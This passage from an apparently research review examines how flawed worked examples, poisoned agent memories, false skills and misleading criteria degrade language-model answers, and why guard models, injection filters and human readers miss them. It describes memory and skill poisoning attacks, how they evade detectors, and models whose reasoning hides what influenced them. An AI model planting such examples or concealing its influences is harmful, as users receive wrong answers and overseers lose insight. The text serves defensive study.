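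On GSM8K, a GPT-4o agent scored 82.6% with no memory, 91.4% with an ordinary memory and 40.3% with the manipulated one. A different agent running on GPT-5.4 scored 96.0%, 98.9% and 28.6% under the same conditions. The correct solutions alone were not enough to cause this, since removing the warnings cut the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 59.1% to 14.6%. The attack also had little effect when most of the cases the agent was summarising were ordinary.

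In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on commentary. Some agents turn their successes into a "skill", a written procedure that they reuse. In this study, the attacker chose up to 15 genuine successes for the agent to learn from and added notes crediting each one to a particular habit, which was appropriate in those tasks but not in general.

The researchers tested two skill-learning systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash. One always loads the skill, and its accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. Random guessing would do far better, so the agent must have been following a rule that reversed its answers. The other system retrieves skills when they seem relevant, and its accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 57.6%. The systems differ in other ways too, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

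The study's headline success rate of 95.7% comes from the first of these tests. In the other five combinations of task and system, the rate ranged from 17.9% to 73.7%. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the agent applied the planted rule, but in the first test it did so 98.6% of the time even without an attack. Frequent use of a rule therefore doesn't show that an attack caused it or that it does harm. In another test, the attack lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%, but removing the added notes raised it to 96%. As in *OEP*, the genuine successes did little damage without misleading commentary.

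Zhang and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks that put the bad behaviour directly into the records. The learning system rejected the material in 24 of 36 attempts, and the complete behaviour became part of a skill in only three, so getting it stored can be difficult for an attacker.

A memory can mislead an agent even without misleading commentary. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares a clean memory with a manipulated one in 1,016 artificial cases. Some manipulations changed only which true experiences the agent kept, or the order in which it processed them. The table gives the percentage of queries on which the agent switched to the bad behaviour in multiple-choice tests. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest.

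| What the researchers manipulated | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the memory itself | 20.4 | 90.6 |
| The evidence, by adding invented experiences | 19.1 | 78.5 |
| The context that shows when a true experience applies | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Which true experiences the agent kept | 52.4 | 84.3 |
| The order in which the agent processed them | 37.1 | 95.1 |

All three manipulations of true experiences were more effective against Claude Sonnet 5 than inventing false ones. Given identical experiences, DeepSeek V4 Flash kept to the right behaviour in 77.5% of cases when their order was random and in 42.1% when the researchers chose it. Similarly, in Jiao and colleagues' operator task, a wrong example did more harm in some positions than in others.

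*MemForm* measures whether manipulated memories change a model's behaviour, but does not give separate rates for how often those memories are stored or retrieved. It counts only queries that the model handled correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory, so the set of queries differs between models. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against treating the rates as a safety ranking or as estimates of how often such attacks would succeed in deployed systems.

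Artificial histories may also be a poor guide to how agents treat their own experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where a change had made a previously correct procedure out of date. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88% of the time when given a hand-written history of the same task that included a step to check the result. The agents given this history had copied the checking step along with the rest of the procedure. When the researchers removed that step from the history, success fell to 58%.

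## Why safety filters and human readers miss flawed examples

Many deployed systems run safety filters on the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out, and people often read the answers as well. A wrong worked example can get past both. The argument that filters will miss it has two premises:

1. Filters look for prohibited content, or for instructions that conflict with what the user wants.
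2. A wrong sum contains neither.

Safety filters would probably not stop a prompt that wrongly gives 143 as the sum of 86 and 57 in base 9, though they do react to some flawed material.

### What filters look for

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) explains that most safety filters are separate guard models. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model discussed in *ReasoningGuard* (2025), takes a prompt and its response and returns either "safe" or "unsafe". A wrong sum in a homework prompt doesn't count as unsafe.

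Other filters, such as PIGuard and Llama Prompt Guard 2, are classifiers that detect prompt injection. They flag text meant to redirect a model, and a solved problem contains no such text.

Some detectors look for unusual text rather than harmful content or commands. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how unpredictable a text is and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) reports that when this method was tested on poisoned plans retrieved from an agent's memory, low thresholds flagged too many harmless plans and high ones missed too many poisoned plans.

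A wrong sum could be even harder to catch with a perplexity filter. In base 9, 86 + 57 = 154 is correct and 86 + 57 = 143 is wrong, but 143 is the right answer in decimal, so the wrong example must be far more common in ordinary text. The filter might therefore assign a higher perplexity to the correct example than to the wrong one.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* describes two further kinds of detector, both designed for agent memory. One flags entries that look unusual, and the other checks a cryptographic signature to confirm who wrote an entry. Neither checks whether the entry is true. An attacker can get past the first by planting so many similar false entries that they look normal, and past the second by taking over a plugin that already has permission to write to the memory. An honest mistake passes both checks because it looks ordinary and its author was allowed to write it.

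### Whether a flawed example contains anything suspicious

The second premise is most convincing for a plain error like 143. But planted examples often come with other text that a filter might notice even if it can't tell that the lesson is wrong. The examples in BadChain contain an odd trigger phrase. The attacks in *OEP* and *SkillPoison* used correct solutions with misleading warnings or notes, and did much less damage without that added text.

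Neither an honest mistake nor a planted example that applies a wrong rule without comment has such additions, so these two are the hardest for a filter to catch.

### Why filters rarely check correctness

To check whether each example is correct, a filter would have to know what the task is and solve the problem. If the prompt never names the task, the filter would have to infer it from the same examples it is supposed to check.

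Computation is another obstacle. A filter that reads a prompt already needs a separate pass through a guard model. Working through every example would take much more computation, and a filter that could do this reliably could often answer the query itself.

Such a filter would also flag a lot of legitimate text. Textbooks present common mistakes so that students can avoid them, and contrastive prompts include a wrong explanation on purpose. A homework checker would be useless if the filter blocked students' wrong sums. The filter would also treat a teacher's slip like sabotage, which is a problem if an alarm blocks the user or reports an attack.

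### Tests on what agents have learned

Direct tests of guard models on false worked examples appear to be rare. The closest evidence concerns written guidance that agents have drawn from earlier tasks. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory equates routine cleanup with clearing the entire workspace. When a later task asks the agent to delete only temporary files, it deletes files it should have kept.

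Chen and colleagues classified guidance by its effects. They ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original guidance and once with a neutral version that no longer told the agent what to do. They counted guidance as risky if an attack succeeded only with the original version, or if the agent completed its proper task only with the neutral one.

The table shows the percentage of risky guidance that each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 10% of the harmless guidance. The ranges cover three agents. A detector that guessed at random would catch 10%.

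| Detector | MemForm | CIK-Bench | SMP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 27–34 | 50–57 | 22–29 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 30–32 | 47–52 | 25–31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge | 46–49 | 41–42 | 43–46 |

The two injection filters were clearly better than chance at detecting corrupted guidance, but on two of the three tests they missed about two thirds of it or more.

Most of the safety filters' alarms would also be false, because risky guidance is uncommon. In the MemForm test with GPT-6 Luna as the agent, about 14% of the guidance was risky. Out of 1,000 pieces of guidance, Llama Prompt Guard 2 would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 86.

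Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than either filter, yet it also missed more than half. One likely reason is that the same advice can help in one task and do harm in another, so its wording may not reveal the risk. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues for measuring how much each retrieved memory changes an agent's behaviour, instead of only flagging suspicious content. The simplest way is to rerun the task without each memory in turn, so an agent that retrieves ten memories needs ten extra runs.

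Chen and colleagues also used PIGuard to protect working agents from three attacks. The first directly overrides the agent's stored experience. The second is adapted from *MemoryGraft*, which plants false records of success. The third, sleeper memory poisoning, plants memories that take effect in later tasks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without the filter and then with it.

| Attack | STATE-Bench | AppWorld | MemoryArena |
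|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 53.8 → 19.7 | 44.6 → 17.2 | 62.3 → 26.5 |
| False records of success | 49.7 → 37.1 | 56.8 → 46.9 | 67.9 → 56.7 |
| Sleeper memories | 57.4 → 50.3 | 52.7 → 46.1 | 71.6 → 63.8 |

PIGuard reduced the success rate of the direct override by about 60%, but it reduced the success rate of the false records by only 16 to 25% and of the sleeper memories by 11 to 13%. This fits the argument that injection filters react less to attacks that look less like commands. PIGuard would probably do even worse on false sums, since a worked sum looks even less like a command, but this is an inference from results on a different kind of text.

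### False criteria that leave the task unchanged

An attacker can also give a model a false standard for judging the query. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) had models identify spam emails, toxic comments and negative reviews. They added false criteria to the text that the models had to judge, but left the user's instruction unchanged. In base 9, an attacker could do something similar by adding a note next to 62 + 58 that a column carries only at ten. Like a flawed worked example, such a note changes how the model does the task without changing which task it does.

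Liu and colleagues compared this attack with several older ones that try to replace the user's task with a new one. They then added a protective instruction to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with this defence. "Combined" and "Topic" are two of the older attacks.

| Model and task | Combined | Topic | False criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, spam | 100 → 64.2 | 100 → 100 | 92.7 → 86.9 |
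| Qwen3-4B, toxic comments | 55.2 → 7.5 | 100 → 100 | 89.9 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative reviews | 13.8 → 1.8 | 100 → 100 | 78.2 → 77.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B, spam | 100 → 67.8 | 93.5 → 73.1 | 96.1 → 96.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B, toxic comments | 100 → 25.6 | 100 → 99.9 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B, negative reviews | 100 → 1.6 | 99.9 → 45.6 | 93.9 → 94.4 |

The defence greatly weakened the Combined attack but hardly affected false criteria. The Topic attack is an exception among the goal-changing attacks because it still worked every time on Qwen3-4B. On Gemma, the defence reduced its success in two of the three tasks.

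Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model was still following the user by adding side instructions to the spam task, such as a request to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Gemma followed this request 98% of the time when the email contained false criteria, but at most 49% of the time under the goal-changing attacks. A monitor that only checks whether the model is still doing the user's task would therefore rarely flag a model that applies false criteria.

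These results support the argument about filters only indirectly, because the defences don't block any text. The protective instruction is part of the prompt, and two other defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to ignore commands in the material it reads. False criteria succeeded 47 to 59% of the time against StruQ. Against SecAlign, they succeeded 55% of the time on spam but only 15% on toxic comments and 23% on reviews, so a defence designed for commands may also offer some protection against false criteria. The Topic attack succeeded more often than false criteria against SecAlign on spam, at 85%.

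Liu and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the original instruction when the text contained false criteria. The drop was smaller than under the goal-changing attacks, but large enough to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. This method may not work for flawed demonstrations. A model is supposed to pay attention to the examples in a few-shot prompt, so a correct example could draw as much attention away from the instruction as a wrong one.

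### Errors that look natural at a glance

If the filters catch nothing, a person may still notice that the answer is wrong. But the user of a homework checker normally sees only the solution the model writes, not the examples in the prompt.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (*Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs*, 2024) tested whether readers notice tampering in a solution. Their attack, SEED, puts errors in a partial solution rather than in examples. They imagine a dishonest company running a service between the user and the model. The company starts the solution with some false steps, the model finishes it, and the user sees all of it as one piece of reasoning.

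Twenty PhD students in computer science read solutions to mathematics problems and common-sense questions and judged whether each came from a model under attack. They flagged 15 to 21% of the solutions produced under the SEED attack and 8 to 9% of the clean ones. GPT-4o made the same judgment on two sets of mathematics problems and flagged between 1 and 42% of the SEED solutions, depending on the problems and on which model had written the solutions.

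Some of the SEED solutions contained little to notice, because the model had still reached the right answer. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured detection on successful attacks alone, for two of the four models. Even then, GPT-4o flagged at most 34% of them.

The study with students is weak evidence about careful readers. The students had at most ten seconds per solution and were told to judge whether it was coherent without doing any calculations, so they were judging whether it looked strange at a glance. A teacher who checked every line would presumably find many more of the errors.

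The students flagged 96 to 97% of the solutions produced under BadChain, the only attack in the comparison that uses flawed demonstrations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the extra step that BadChain adds to change the final answer. So flawed examples don't always lead to natural-looking mistakes, and whether they do probably depends on what the model copies. A model that copies decimal addition writes an ordinary-looking sum with no extra step, which should be much harder to spot in ten seconds.

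### Explanations that don't mention the example

A reader would have some warning if a model's explanation mentioned that the model had followed an example, but older models' explanations rarely did. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, including patterns in the worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

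Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on reasoning models. In one test, the prompt contained a worked example with a wrong answer, followed by the same question as the query. The prompt also included a warning that some answers might be wrong. In another, a black square marked the right answer in easy examples, then appeared in the query next to an option that could be wrong. In a third, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer.

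The researchers looked only at cases where a model had switched to the suggested answer, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the influence. The table gives percentages. The first three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Switched because of wrong example | Disclosed wrong example | Disclosed black square | Disclosed professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.5 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 59.4 |
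| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 68.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The reasoning models disclosed the wrong example much more often than the other models, but in fewer than half of cases. All three disclosed the professor's opinion more often than the examples. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others.

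A model's mention of an example isn't reliable evidence that the example changed its answer. When DeepSeek R1's output cited the wrong example as an influence, its answer had switched in only about 37% of cases.

The wrong-example test is also unusual because the example and the query were the same question. The model could copy the answer without learning a wrong method and applying it to a new question. Copying an answer may be easier for a model to report than learning a rule.

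A model may acknowledge an influence in its reasoning, but the user won't see this if the product shows only the final answer.

Text inside a model's reasoning can also influence its output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting a thought into a model's reasoning with an instruction to leave something out, such as Einstein's name. As the title indicates, the outputs changed but the models did not disclose the reason.

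However, readers can spot an error in an explanation that doesn't mention its source. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples of reasoning that changed to fit a hint but never mentioned it. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. A careful reader could notice this odd step without knowing about the hint. A model that has copied decimal addition from an example into a base 9 problem might write "2 + 8 is 10, write 0, carry 1". Anyone who knows base 9 can see the mistake, even if the model doesn't mention the example.

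### Complete and coherent wrong answers

Readers who don't know the right method have to rely on other signs, such as whether the explanation is complete and supports the answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found that these signs hardly change when a model goes wrong.

The test used 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, and the passage lowered their average accuracy by 12.3 points, from about 59% to 46%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it.

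Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses using a reference solution. The table gives the results in percent for prompts that asked for an explanation.

| What the grader checked | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer was correct | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| The reasoning matched the reference solution | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| The response contained an explanation | 93.2 | 92.4 |
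| The final answer followed from the reasoning | 85.9 | 84.6 |

The models still explained their answers almost as often, and the answers still followed from the explanations. Akimitsu concludes that nothing in a response shows that it is wrong, and that detecting the error requires an outside check, such as a known answer or an independent solver.

That conclusion is too strong for readers who know the subject. The share of responses with correct reasoning fell almost as much as the share with correct answers, so the grader could usually find the fault in the reasoning when it had the reference solution. Readers who didn't know what the reasoning should have been would miss these errors.

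The title's claim that models become more confident also has weak support. When the passage was present, models rated the problems about 0.2 points easier on a ten-point scale, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

The passage was irrelevant text, not a worked example, and nothing suggests that a false example would cause the same loss. But a model that consistently follows a false rule should also give a complete explanation that supports its answer. Reasoning models had no clear advantage in this test. The 17 models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and the five with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, but that difference could be chance.

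The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that looked easy. Akimitsu had each model rate the difficulty of the original problems beforehand. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of the difference arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on those could not fall. Still, someone who checks a model's work only on problems that look hard would miss many of these errors.

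## How misleading a model with examples differs from a jailbreak

Refusal training and most safety filters exist to stop a model from producing prohibited content, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past them. A flawed example differs from a jailbreak in most of the ways that matter to someone trying to prevent either, although both make a model misbehave through text alone.

| | Flawed example | Jailbreak |
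|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The model answers an acceptable question incorrectly | The model produces content that its developer's policy prohibits |
| Who suffers | Often the user, who relies on the answer | Often other people |
| Who supplies the text | A developer, a prompt seller, a contributor to a shared collection, or the agent's own memory | Usually the user |
| What counts as success | A wrong answer where the model would otherwise have been right | Any response that the model should have refused |
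| Whether the output looks wrong | Often not, unless the reader knows the right method | Usually, to anyone who knows the policy |
| Which defence applies | Checks on the examples and the answer | Refusal training and safety filters |

The table describes typical cases, and most rows have exceptions. An honest mistake, for instance, has no attacker who could succeed.

### A specific output or any unsafe one

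Anwar and colleagues instead distinguish the two by the attacker's goal. What they call a hijacking attack aims to force one specific output, while a jailbreak succeeds if it gets any unsafe response. They compare this to attacks on image classifiers, where a targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong label and an untargeted one accepts any wrong label. A hijacking attack that forces an unsafe output is also a jailbreak.

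The distinction suits their experiments, in which a model predicts a number and an attacker can sometimes control the prediction by replacing one example. No number is unsafe in this task, so the attacker can only aim to make the model predict a particular wrong number.

The specificity of an attacker's aim is a separate question from which standard the output breaks, and it is a less reliable way to tell flawed examples in general from jailbreaks. The ICLPoison attack only tries to lower a model's accuracy, as Anwar and colleagues point out, and an accidental error has no target at all. Many jailbreaks do have a specific target, since a person who asks for help with a crime wants an answer to that request and not just any prohibited text.

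### Integrity violations and misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which starts from the attacker's goal. In the latest edition, from March 2025, NIST (2025) lists four goals for attacks on systems that generate text or images:

- An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system reliably.
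- An integrity violation makes the system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker.
- A privacy compromise reveals restricted information, such as training data or a user's documents.
- Misuse enablement gets round the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

Someone who plants an example that makes a homework checker add in decimal commits an integrity violation. A jailbreak, by contrast, normally enables misuse. NIST defines it as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user.

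NIST calls an attack indirect prompt injection when a third party tampers with something the model reads. In many of these attacks the main user is harmed, and the change in the model's behaviour may be too subtle for that user to notice. This description fits a false record in an agent's memory quite well, but the name fits less well because it suggests a hidden instruction, and a wrong sum contains none. Knowledge base poisoning, which belongs to the same category, is a closer match. In that attack, an attacker adds material to a database that the system searches for its answers.

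NIST's taxonomy lists some techniques under several goals, so knowing how an attack works isn't enough to tell which goal it serves. It lists jailbreaking, for example, among the ways to violate integrity, since a third party can use it to replace the developer's instructions.

### The mechanism they share

Harmful examples in a prompt can also weaken a model's refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, explain this as a temporary form of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. In two models with seven and eight billion parameters, they tracked the hidden state for a fixed harmful request. As the number of harmful examples grew, it moved step by step away from the region typical of harmful requests and towards the region typical of harmless ones. They describe the shift as

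ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η / N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here Z(x) is the hidden state for the request x, N is the number of examples, and η is a step size. L measures how badly the model predicts the answer yᵢ to the example question xᵢ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each example pushes the hidden state in the direction that training on that example would move it.

The formula doesn't require the examples to be harmful. If the examples are base-9 questions with decimal answers, it describes a model gradually shifting towards decimal addition. On this account, the same process that weakens a model's refusals also causes these addition errors.

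However, the evidence for this account is limited. Chen and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that examples act like a step of gradient descent, so the formula can't confirm that assumption. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks designed for gradient descent did not transfer well even to small GPT-2-style models, which suggests that those models learn from examples in some other way. The formula also averages over the examples, so with a fixed step size, 50 similar examples would have about the same effect as five. Yet Chen and colleagues set out to explain why more examples have a stronger effect.

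Harmful examples in a jailbreak and false examples in other prompts both set a pattern that the model continues against a tendency it acquired in training. Harmful examples have to overcome refusal training, while false examples have to overcome whatever the model learned about the subject.

### Narrow bad examples and broadly harmful answers

Some experiments fall between the two categories. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, reported that narrow bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect with no change to the weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when the instructions prioritised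 the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply that "context" is too vague a term here. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless financial or sports advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. One version of the prompt presented the bad advice as an assistant's earlier answers, and the other presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts from documents. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, and a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

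When the advice was presented as an assistant's answers, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after financial examples and 32.3% after sports examples, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% with the documents. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For example, when a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each response found similar rates.

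The number of examples mattered in an unexpected way. The table gives the percentage of coherent responses from Gemini that were misaligned.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

Two examples of bad financial advice had as much effect as eight, and longer prompts had much less effect, partly because the model refused more often. This is the opposite of the pattern Chen and colleagues describe for weakened refusals. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for each row, so the particular examples they added could have caused the decline.

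The second row matters more for flawed examples. False beliefs are merely incorrect, and the researchers included them as a harmless comparison. Gemini gave no misaligned responses without examples, so a few factual errors were enough to make it give harmful answers to questions on other subjects. This may be because the model inferred a broader task than the examples required, such as "answer badly" instead of "repeat common myths".

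Other models reacted less or not at all. With false beliefs as examples, 12.5% of Grok 4.1's responses and 6.2% of Kimi K2.5's were misaligned. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses, but this part of the study used only 32 responses per condition, too few to reliably detect a rate of a few percent. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples.

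Liu and colleagues conclude that examples mislead a model only if they are bad and the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue. When they presented documents with bad advice in this way, 54.3% of responses to the unrelated questions were misaligned in both subjects. Sensible advice of the same length, presented the same way, produced no misaligned responses. Labelling the bad answers as negative examples also eliminated the effect. The researchers concede that ordinary instruction-following would predict the same results, because a model that continues bad behaviour will behave badly.

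In a comparison of two models, the source of the text made a difference for only one. The bad financial advice appeared either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool, and the user asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini did so in about half of cases with either source. Grok did so in 35.2% of cases when the advice appeared to be its own and in 1.0% when it came from a tool. Depending on the model, an agent that replays its past answers as examples may therefore be at more risk than one that reads the same text as data.

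In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that examples and fine-tuning do the same thing to a model. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and scored how evil their responses to a wide range of prompts were, from 0 to 100. The average was 27.7, and responses were less evil the further a prompt was from the training data in the model's internal representation, with a correlation of −0.75. They then put eight evil answers into the prompts of the original models. The average was 17.5, and the correlation was positive, at 0.43. This is evidence against treating examples as temporary fine-tuning, but the comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning data was code, while the examples were answers to general questions.

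The misaligned answers are hard to classify. They resemble an integrity violation because the users' questions were acceptable, which left the model nothing to refuse, and because the person harmed is the one who follows the advice. But the advice can also be content that a safety policy prohibits, so a safety filter might catch it.

### A wrong dose, an honest mistake and a misled moderator

A wrong medical calculation can do serious harm without breaking any content rule. Suppose a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and a worked example in the prompt skips the conversion from pounds to kilograms. The correct dose for a child weighing 44 pounds (about 20 kilograms) is 200 milligrams, but a model that repeats this mistake answers 440 milligrams. The question was legitimate, and nothing in the response would trigger a content filter.

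Errors of this kind can occur without an attacker. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI system whose reasoning for 25 patients had a sensible clinical structure but contained false facts. In three cases it misidentified the same heart drug, each time differently and once as an opioid. For 11 patients it applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines. These errors came from the system's faulty knowledge, not from examples, but an error copied from an example would be just as hard for a clinician to spot.

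A filter can look for such errors if its developers build it for the subject. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes 18,000 training examples of medical calculations prepared for this purpose, including cases with the wrong formula, misread values, faulty unit conversions and arithmetic errors. Such a filter is very different from one that recognises requests for weapons, and it would not catch errors in base-9 addition.

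An example can also be flawed by accident, whereas NIST's definition of a jailbreak includes the intention to get round a restriction. The NIST taxonomy's lead author, Apostol Vassilev, defines adversarial risk as deliberate action by motivated adversaries, so the taxonomy doesn't cover a teacher who mistypes 154 as 155.

In content moderation, one error can belong to both categories. Suppose a website uses a model to sort comments into toxic and harmless, and the examples in its prompt label threats as harmless. The model then misclassifies threats, which is a failure of correctness, and the site publishes comments that its policy prohibits. An attacker who planted those examples would have violated the system's integrity to get around a content rule, without making the model write anything prohibited.

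### Why a refusal rate says little about false examples

These cases suggest that misleading a model with examples and jailbreaking it differ mainly in the goal or, when nobody has a goal, in the standard the output fails to meet. Their mechanisms overlap too much to distinguish them. A prompt full of bad examples can produce a wrong sum, a weakened refusal or reckless advice, depending on what the examples contain and what the user asks next.

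It doesn't follow that one test can cover both. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 prompts from eleven categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and privacy. Each model received the plain prompts and then versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = (share of safe responses to plain prompts) − (share of safe responses under attack)

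On the jailbreak benchmark, unsafe responses rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The formula for this gap resembles the one for the total loss from flawed examples, but it counts unsafe responses, and none of the benchmark's eleven categories covers a wrong calculation. MLCommons' general safety benchmark has a category for specialised advice, which comes closer, but the jailbreak benchmark leaves it out.

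Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 base-9 sums right with correct examples and 30 right with flawed ones. Its accuracy has fallen by 60 points, but all 200 responses are safe by the jailbreak benchmark's standard, so the resilience gap is zero.

Refusals also affect the two kinds of score differently, since a model that declines every request gets a perfect safety score but solves no arithmetic problems. Maple and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. In their results, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts, possibly because these models refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such refusals wouldn't protect them from an example like 86 + 57 = 143, because it doesn't resemble a jailbreak.

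Maple and colleagues treat safety on ordinary prompts and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because two models with similar scores on the first can differ greatly on the second. A model's refusal rate should be an even weaker guide to how it handles false examples, where it has to answer correctly and refusing doesn't help.

No published study seems to have measured both properties in the same models. In the nearest comparison, GPT-5.5 gave no misaligned responses in the tests by Liu and colleagues, while the false theories in FakeContext-Bench often misled the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The versions and the tests both differ, so this only illustrates how a model family could do well on one and badly on the other.

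A developer who wants to know how a model handles false examples therefore has to test it directly with such examples, on questions with known answers. The test should cover deliberate attacks, but also the random mistakes that honest people make, which don't belong in a jailbreak benchmark.

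## What protects against flawed examples

A developer who finds that a model follows false examples can keep them out of the prompt, change how the model handles the prompt, or train the model to resist them. Keeping them out usually takes the fewest resources, and it works with any model.

### Checking examples before use

The simplest measure is to restrict who can add examples to a collection or to an agent's memory. This takes little effort and keeps outsiders from adding flawed examples, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes or errors that an agent saves from its own work.

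Recording where each example came from makes it easier to clean up after a flawed one is found, though it doesn't prevent any harm by itself. If one planted example turns up, the developer can remove everything from the same source. For agents that save general lessons, the developer also needs a record of which tasks each lesson came from, because a false lesson can persist after the task that produced it ends.

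A program can check some answers by calculation. For a base-9 sum, it can convert the numbers to decimal, add them, and convert the total back. It would therefore reject an example that gives 143 or 152 for 86 + 57. But it would accept every example in NoRa, where only the reasoning is flawed.

When no program can compute the answer, a second model can judge the example. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are wrong, and the second model rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It removes 18 wrong and 49 correct examples, leaving 933, of which 2 are wrong. In a large collection, losing 49 correct examples hardly matters.

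This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the flaws. A checker that tends to add in decimal would reject 154 and keep 143. Finding an error can also be harder than solving the problem. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MR-GSM8K, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a given solution and explain it. The model succeeded in only 18.2% of cases, though it could reliably solve the problems itself. When Xiong and colleagues let a language model decide which tasks an agent should remember, their driving agent did worse than with its original memory.

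### Leaving the examples out

A developer can also drop the examples altogether. Whether this pays depends on how likely they are to be flawed. If p is that probability and A is accuracy, the examples are worth keeping as long as

(1 − p) · A(correct) + p · A(flawed) > A(zero-shot)

In the NoRa results of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on family relations was 45.7% with correct examples, 32.8% on average with examples containing false steps, and 40.0% without examples. Keeping the examples and leaving them out give the same expected accuracy when p, the chance that the examples are flawed, is about 44%, so the developer should keep them if p is lower. In translating commands into symbols, accuracy was 26.0% with flawed examples and 8.8% without examples, so the developer should keep them at any value of p.

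Leaving out the examples fails in the command task because only they show which symbols to use. The same is true of Jiao and colleagues' hidden arithmetic operators and of a company's private numbering scheme. If the developer knows the rule, stating it in the prompt may work instead of examples. The statement could be wrong too, but one sentence is easier to proofread than eight worked solutions. In school mathematics, strong recent models gain little from examples, so leaving them out does almost no harm.

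### Self-correction and voting

If the examples have to stay, the model itself may be able to deal with the errors. Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on NoRa. In self-correction, the model reviews its own answer. In self-consistency, it answers several times and the most common answer is used. In other methods, the model rephrases the prompt before answering, or fills in parts of the prompt that have been hidden.

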